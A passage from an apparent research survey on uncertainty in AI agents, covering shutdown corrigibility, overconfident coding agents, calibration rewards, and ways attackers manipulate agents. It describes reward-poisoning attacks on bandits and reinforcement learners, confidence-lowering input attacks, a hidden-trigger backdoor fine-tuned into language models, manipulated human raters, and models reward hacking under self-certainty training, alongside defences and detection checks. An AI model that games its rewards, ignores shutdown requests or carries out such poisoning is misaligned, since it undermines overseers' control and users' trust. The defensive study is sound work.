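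*Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together ensure that a CIRL agent obeys shutdown requests. The agent must know the person's values, know what the person has observed, and be able to carry out the shutdown, and the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown. Under these conditions, the agent can infer from a shutdown request that shutting down is better. Carey's faulty agent fails the first condition.

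Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for developers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate goal that takes priority over the task, so deference no longer has to come from the agent's uncertainty. In physical experiments, LoSBO likewise keeps the safety rule separate from the learned model. Each design still needs some part to be correct, but that part is smaller and easier to check than a whole prior.

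### Overconfidence in language-model agents

Language-model agents that write software must decide when to act, ask or stop, and recent evidence suggests that they overestimate how likely their code is to be correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to existing software. After each attempt, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

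The last two columns of the table show how often a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. In the bug-finding version, the reviewer had to look for faults before giving its estimate.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Ranking, ordinary review | Ranking, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
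| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

An error of this size can change which option looks best. Suppose submitting a correct change is worth +1, submitting a faulty one is worth −1, stopping is worth 0, and asking for a reliable human review subtracts 0.3. If the agent estimates a 77% chance that its change is correct, submitting without review seems to be worth 0.54 and asking for a review 0.47, so the agent submits. At the true rate of 22%, submitting is worth −0.56 and asking −0.08, so the agent should have stopped.

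Watching the agent work did not help much. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks Claude solved than on those it failed. The bug-finding prompt reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost per review. With only 100 tasks, the differences in ranking could be due to chance.

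For GPT, the prompt lowered estimates about equally for good and bad code. Platt scaling, which recalibrates estimates by fitting a simple curve, did much better and reduced the calibration error to 0.01. But it left the ranking score at 0.58, so the agent is still poor at telling which changes need a review.

The test dates from February 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models, so these gaps may not apply to current ones. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues reported tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

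Calibrated confidence in each step doesn't give a calibrated forecast for the whole task. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in every step and is right on 90% of them. If its errors are independent, it completes about 35% of ten-step tasks. If they all fall in the same 10% of tasks, it completes 90%.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards raise confidence

Part of the overconfidence may come from training. When a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its average reward on a question is the probability that it answers correctly. If it answers a training question correctly 60% of the time, training pushes that rate towards 100%. The model becomes almost certain on such questions, and it may stay certain on a similar question where the same answer is wrong.

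In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and calibration error, counted only where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The best policy under this reward gives wrong answers no probability, so keeping any doubt never earns more. Ma and colleagues' claim that this policy must put all its probability on a single correct answer is too strong, since dividing the probability between several correct answers earns just as much.

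The reward also doesn't depend on what the model expected. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *Prospective Hindsight* that the model gets the same update whether it predicted a failure or was sure it would succeed.

### Training agents to report their confidence

A developer can have the agent state a confidence q between 0 and 1 and include it in the reward. One version subtracts a Brier penalty:

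reward = c − λ(q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent is right 30% of the time. Saying 0.9 earns −0.27 on average and saying 0.3 earns 0.09, so honesty pays. A weakness is that a correct answer with q = 0 earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with q = 0.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, designed a reward that keeps the two apart:

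- correct answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. β₁ and β₂ should be equal, because if β₂ were twice β₁, an agent that is right 60% of the time would earn the most on average by reporting 43% confidence. In tests on agents that search for information, rewards of this kind reduced calibration error by up to 68%, and the new version kept accuracy competitive.

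Xuan and colleagues also found that a tool's effect on confidence depends on its type. Training a small Qwen model to use web search raised its average confidence from 0.88 to 0.95 on questions from one dataset that it got wrong with and without tools. Training it to run code lowered its average confidence in wrong answers to a set of competition maths problems from 0.97 to 0.87. They suggest that search results can make a wrong answer seem well supported, while running a program gives definite feedback.

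A single reward for accuracy and calibration can push an overconfident model's confidence in opposite directions. If the model is usually more confident when it is right, reinforcing its correct answers also raises its confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. Ma and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the solution text and the stated confidence separately. The target for confidence depends partly on how many attempts in the group succeeded, so three successes in eight attempts pull it towards 0.375. Across five maths benchmarks, their method had a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B, and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO.

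Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model to predict success before it sees the outcome, then give double weight to attempts where the prediction was wrong. On science questions, 23.9% of predicted successes failed at the end of training, compared with 34.2% for the standard method. Giving extra weight to failures alone reduced the share to 25.0%, so the predictions added little there. On tool-use tasks, the share was 33.6% with the predictions, 36.3% with extra weight on random attempts, and 39.3% with extra weight on failures.

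### Asking for clarification

An agent can't tell from a single confidence number what to do about its doubt. If a user asks for "a shirt" without giving a size or color, the agent should ask. If the request is complete but many products look similar, it should search more carefully.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents score their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about whether the request was complete at each step. The agent asked the user for clarification whenever that uncertainty reached a threshold. The method needs only a prompt, so it works with models available only through a commercial interface.

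The tests covered five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. The measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked. On the household tasks, F1 was on average 73% higher with the method than with a single confidence number, and 36% higher than when the agent could also see its earlier confidence reports. The method scored highest for all five models on the shopping tasks and for four of the five on the household tasks.

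These are relative gains. An agent that asked on every task would get an F1 score of 0.67, because half of the tasks were incomplete. F1 also gives unnecessary and missed questions equal weight. The threshold should depend on what the agent is about to do, because failing to ask before deleting files could do far more harm than an unnecessary question about a shirt, which wastes a few seconds.

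## When the uncertainty is manipulated

The uncertainty errors described in earlier sections arise by accident. Someone who can alter an agent's rewards, inputs or human feedback can also cause them on purpose, often with small changes. Training that rewards a model for its own confidence can have a similar effect without an attacker.

### Falsified rewards

Because an efficient agent seldom retries an option that looks bad, an attacker can hide a good one by falsifying only a few rewards.

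Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, calculated the total size of the reward changes this requires. Their attacker sees each action and reward, and can change the reward before the agent receives it. The attacker aims to make the agent almost always choose a particular inferior machine, without knowing how much any machine pays on average.

In one experiment, the better of two machines paid 0.1 more per pull, and the agent explored at random with probability 1/t in round t. Over 10,000 rounds, this gives about 10 random pulls, about half of them on the better machine. The attacker only has to lower the rewards for those few pulls of the better machine, whereas raising the inferior machine's rewards would mean changing the reward in almost every round. With the attack, the agent pulled the inferior machine in 9,994 rounds instead of 6, which lost it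 about 1,000 units of reward.

Jun and colleagues prove that the attacker's total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, both for this agent and for one that uses upper confidence bounds. Attacking 100 million rounds therefore takes about twice as much total change as attacking 10,000. For upper confidence bounds, Zuo (2020) reduced the growth to the square root of that logarithm in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, and proved the first lower limit on the total change needed.

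Jun and colleagues put no limit on the size of a single change, which is unrealistic for a reward such as a click, which can only be 0 or 1. They leave attacks on Thompson sampling to future work, but they show that an attacker who knows the average payouts can steer any algorithm whose regret grows logarithmically. This includes Thompson sampling in standard bandit problems.

The same weakness exists in problems with many steps. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study an attacker who lowers rewards only when the agent departs from the policy the attacker wants. An efficient learner departs from that policy less and less often, so the average reduction in reward per step tends to zero. The attacker can begin without knowing the environment or the learning algorithm, but the proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions.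 The attacker may also be an ordinary user, such as a seller who fakes purchases to promote a product.

### How much falsification an agent can withstand

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, calculated a safe limit for Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of the long-run value of each action in each state. Their attacker knows the environment and can see this table, but can change each reward by at most Δ. The agent still learns the best policy eventually if

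Δ < (1 − γ) × gap / 2

where γ is the discount factor and the gap is the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions in any state. The limit follows from how rewards add up. Changing every reward by Δ shifts a long-run value by at most Δ/(1 − γ), so two actions can't swap places unless twice that shift exceeds the gap.

With a gap of 0.5, the safe limit is 0.025 for γ = 0.9 but only 0.0025 for γ = 0.99, so an agent that plans further ahead has much less protection. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions, but many developers can't choose their rewards that freely.

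The attack is also much faster if it adapts to what the agent has learned. With a fixed rule for changing rewards, the number of steps needed can grow exponentially with the number of states, because an ε-greedy agent may take that long to visit them all. An adaptive attack needs only a polynomial number of steps if the attacker can make larger changes and wants to control the agent in only a few states. Keeping the agent's value estimates private is therefore a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't stop the attack that Rakhsha and colleagues describe.

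### Exploring despite corrupted rewards

One defence is to widen the confidence intervals. If an attacker can change a machine's rewards by at most C in total, the attack shifts the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the agent adds C/n to the usual width. Suppose C = 5 and a machine's true average reward is 0.6, but the attacker has lowered the observed average to 0.1 over 10 pulls. The added width is 0.5, so the upper bound is about 0.6 before adding the usual width. The agent therefore keeps returning to the machine until it has collected enough rewards that the attacker's changes can no longer hide the machine's value.

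This protection reduces the agent's reward even when nobody attacks. If a machine is worse than the best one by g, the added width stays above g for about C/g pulls. Each of those pulls loses g, so the extra loss is about C per poor machine, or 50 units for ten poor machines with C = 5. The developer also has to guess C, and the protection can fail if the guess is too low.

Researchers have proved guarantees for defences against corrupted rewards mainly in small problems. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) cites guarantees for bandits and for problems whose states can be listed in a table. It also cites one algorithm with a guarantee in a simplified version of deep reinforcement learning, where values are linear and the number of actions is finite. The algorithm's designers tested it on deep networks too, but against an attack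 that Xu and colleagues found to be weak.

Xu and colleagues designed attacks that needed no knowledge of the algorithm or the environment. By changing the rewards in a small fraction of training steps, they made several standard deep learning agents, including DQN and PPO, learn much worse policies in most of their tests.

An agent is harder to attack if it takes a fixed share of its actions at random. In the two-machine example, an agent that pulls at random 1% of the time would try the better machine about 50 times in 10,000 rounds instead of 5, so the attacker would have to falsify about ten times as many rewards. Without an attack, the agent would lose about 5 units from these random pulls.

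More exploration does not always help, though. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) tested agents in 20 by 20 grids where an attacker sometimes reversed the sign of the reward for reaching a goal. When this happened 30% of the time, ε-greedy agents with low exploration rates partly recovered and withstood the attack better than those that explored more. Majadas and colleagues explain that these agents reached a goal more often and still received more true rewards than false ones. Above 40%, every learned policy failed. Because this attacker corrupts the rewards for the best outcomes, returning to neglected options does little to reveal the true rewards.

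### Altered inputs

An attacker can also change what the model sees instead of changing the rewards. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made tiny changes to photographs that lowered image classifiers' confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones. The changes were designed not to alter the answers, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack.

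The table shows the error rate among the answers a user would keep at each confidence threshold, averaged over all thresholds. The attacker could change each color value by at most 0.5% of its range and could see only the target model's answers.

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50 networks | 6.4% | 27.9% |
| VGG16 | 8.1% | 20.8% |
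| VGG16 with dropout, 30 passes | 8.6% | 18.9% |

The ensemble resisted attacks better than a single network, although it takes about five times as much computation. Larger ensembles were even more resistant in tests where the attacker had full access. Dropout helped slightly, and using more passes made no difference. Standard adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, gave no significant protection.

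These defences have at least been tested on deep networks, but only on image classifiers. The attack also works only if the attacker knows the correct answers or has another model that predicts them well.

Galil and El-Yaniv suggest a version of their attack for numerical predictions that would change the disagreement between an ensemble's members, but they did not test it. If it worked on a reward model, lowering the disagreement about a bad answer would remove most of the penalty in a pessimistic score. Raising the disagreement would draw exploration and human labeling toward answers the attacker chose.

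Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked language models by rewording questions while trying to preserve their meaning. On 29% of questions, replacing words with synonyms lowered the model's stated confidence, by an average of 18.5 points. The answers often changed too, including 22% of the originally correct ones, so this attack was less selective than the one on images.

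Averaging several sampled answers did not help. When Llama-3-8B answered questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, the synonyms lowered its average confidence by 0.5 points when it gave a single reasoned answer and by 4.7 points when several were averaged. Most of the other defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made things worse. In their main tests, they used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now old, and tried only to lower confidence. For an agent that asks for help when it is unsure, lower confidence mostly causes unnecessary questions. Raising its confidence would be more dangerous, because the agent might act without asking.

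An attacker who can fine-tune the model can hide the weakness more thoroughly. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes an attack that trains a model to respond to a hidden trigger in the prompt. When the trigger is present, the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the answer choices but still gives its original answer slightly more than the others. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

### Manipulated raters

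An agent that asks people about what it is most uncertain of gives extra influence to those who answer. This is an inference from how such systems choose and use labels, not an experimental finding. If a reward model is most uncertain about tax law and one rater answers most of the tax questions, that rater largely decides what the model learns about tax.

Each dishonest label also counts for more when the system needs fewer labels. If a system needs 20,000 labels instead of 200,000, as in the Google DeepMind study, 200 dishonest labels make up 1% of the total instead of 0.1%.

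Contradictory votes from raters can keep the agent asking. In the earlier example, four reward functions predicted 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 for a pair of answers, with a variance of 0.125. If two raters both prefer the first answer, the variance falls to 0.017. If they disagree, it falls only to 0.115, and further evenly split votes cannot bring it below 0.09, because none of the functions predicts an even split. Adding a function that predicts 0.5 would solve this, since split votes would make it increasingly probable. Limiting how often the system asks about similar pairs is simpler, but may also leave honest disagreements unresolved.

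A developer can also limit the influence of any one rater. If nobody may supply more than 2% of the labels on a topic, a group needs at least 25 members to supply half of them. The limit may be impractical for topics that few people understand.

Another option is to have three randomly assigned raters judge each pair and use the majority choice. If 10% of raters are dishonest and always vote against an answer that all honest raters prefer, they win the vote only 2.8% of the time. This requires three times as many labels.

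Randomly chosen questions make it easier to compare raters, because the agent's uncertainty doesn't determine which questions each rater sees. If the system chooses 10% of 20,000 questions at random and gives each one to several raters, the developer can look for raters who disagree with the others unusually often. But a rater with an honest minority opinion may also disagree often, so disagreement alone doesn't prove manipulation.

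*RewardUQ* cites a method that uses uncertainty to estimate the quality of each comparison, then weights the comparison by that estimate. Giving uncertain comparisons less weight could limit the damage from false labels, but it could also discard honest labels on unfamiliar answers, which are the labels the agent most needs.

### Training a model on its own confidence

Some training methods use the model's confidence in place of correct answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which rewards a language model for self-certainty. For each token, this is

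c = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × p(v))

where V is the number of possible tokens and p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a self-certainty of 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The formula does not depend on which token is correct. A right-or-wrong reward can also make a model overconfident, as Ma and colleagues found, but it at least gives wrong answers no reward.

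Intuitor averages self-certainty over each solution and favours solutions that score higher than others for the same problem. Its designers found that maximising self-certainty directly made the model collapse, but this relative comparison kept training stable. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found that the comparison can also fail. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor on maths problems, and between steps 30 and 80 the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4% to zero.

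The training had helped before that collapse, with Intuitor's best version of the model averaging 43.5% on 12 maths and science benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for the original. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found the same pattern across several rewards based on a model's own outputs. These rewards helped when the model's initial confidence matched correctness, but every method eventually failed, whatever the training settings.

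Lu and colleagues propose a more selective reward. They sort a solution's tokens by self-certainty and compare ten overlapping parts of this ranking with the same parts of other solutions. A solution earns a reward only if it wins in at least eight of the ten parts against at least three quarters of its competitors. The final Qwen3-1.7B model averaged 45.3%, slightly above the 43.8% from ordinary training with correct answers. The method excludes solutions shorter than 550 tokens, and the main comparison used only one training run of 115 steps per model. The method still rewards confidence, so longer training might end in the same collapse.

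A related method rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites experiments in which this training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Ding explains this with a theoretical model in which problems share some parameters. A slight general preference, such as one for a particular number, gains strength from every problem at once. If it grows before the model being trained has settled on separate answers, that model gives the same answer to everything.

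In Ding's simulations, this happens when the number of problems exceeds roughly

2.6 / (λ² × G)

where λ is the strength of the shared influence and G is larger when the model is less confident at the start. Suppose λ = 0.2 and the model makes three attempts per problem. If it initially gives its preferred answers a probability of 62%, the limit is about 130 problems. At 73%, the limit is about 1,100, and above 79% the simplified model does not collapse at all.

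Ding also tested the explanation on a small neural network. Removing the shared influence prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which supports the proposed cause. But predictions from the network's initial state were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time. A bonus for varied answers stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but the network then collapsed in another way.

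Rewarding calibration as well as correctness is safer, but it can leave the model unable to recognise its own mistakes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such a reward lowered calibration error but did not make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model initially used only a few high confidence values and rarely produced low ones, so training mostly shifted it among the values it already used.

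The model can also misunderstand the confidence scale. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. The model probably read the scale of 0 to 100 as 0 to 10, because it often gave a confidence of 10 while explaining that it was very sure.

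Labelled examples can limit the effect of self-certainty. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) gives less weight to self-certainty when the model's reasoning has weak support, and more weight to a labelled example for the same question. Self-certainty stayed lower during training than it did with Intuitor. The developer has to pay for the labels, and questions without them don't get this correction.

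### Checks on data the agent did not select

A developer can catch the collapse in self-certainty training by regularly testing the model on held-out problems with known answers. Lu and colleagues ran such tests every ten steps. In one variant of Intuitor, accuracy fell from 73.1% at step 20 to 63.1% at step 30, so a developer could have stopped training and restored the earlier version long before accuracy reached zero.

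Falsified rewards are harder to detect because there may be few of them. In the two-machine attack, the agent pulled the better machine only 6 times in 10,000 rounds, so checking a random 1% of rewards would have about a 6% chance of including any of those pulls. Retrying actions that the agent has abandoned and measuring their rewards through a separate channel is more effective. Each reward in that experiment had a standard deviation of 0.1, so a hundred independent measurements per machine would estimate the difference between their averages to within about 0.03, enough to reveal the gap of 0.1. Retrying abandoned actions is reasonable for advertisements but not for actions that could cause serious harm.

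To detect attacks on inputs, the developer needs to have people label some of the inputs that the deployed system receives, then check whether the model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. A clean test set can't reveal these attacks because it contains no hidden triggers and none of the altered images or questions that an attacker sends. A sample of real inputs can still miss a rare trigger. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 500 prompts will include no example about 61% of the time.
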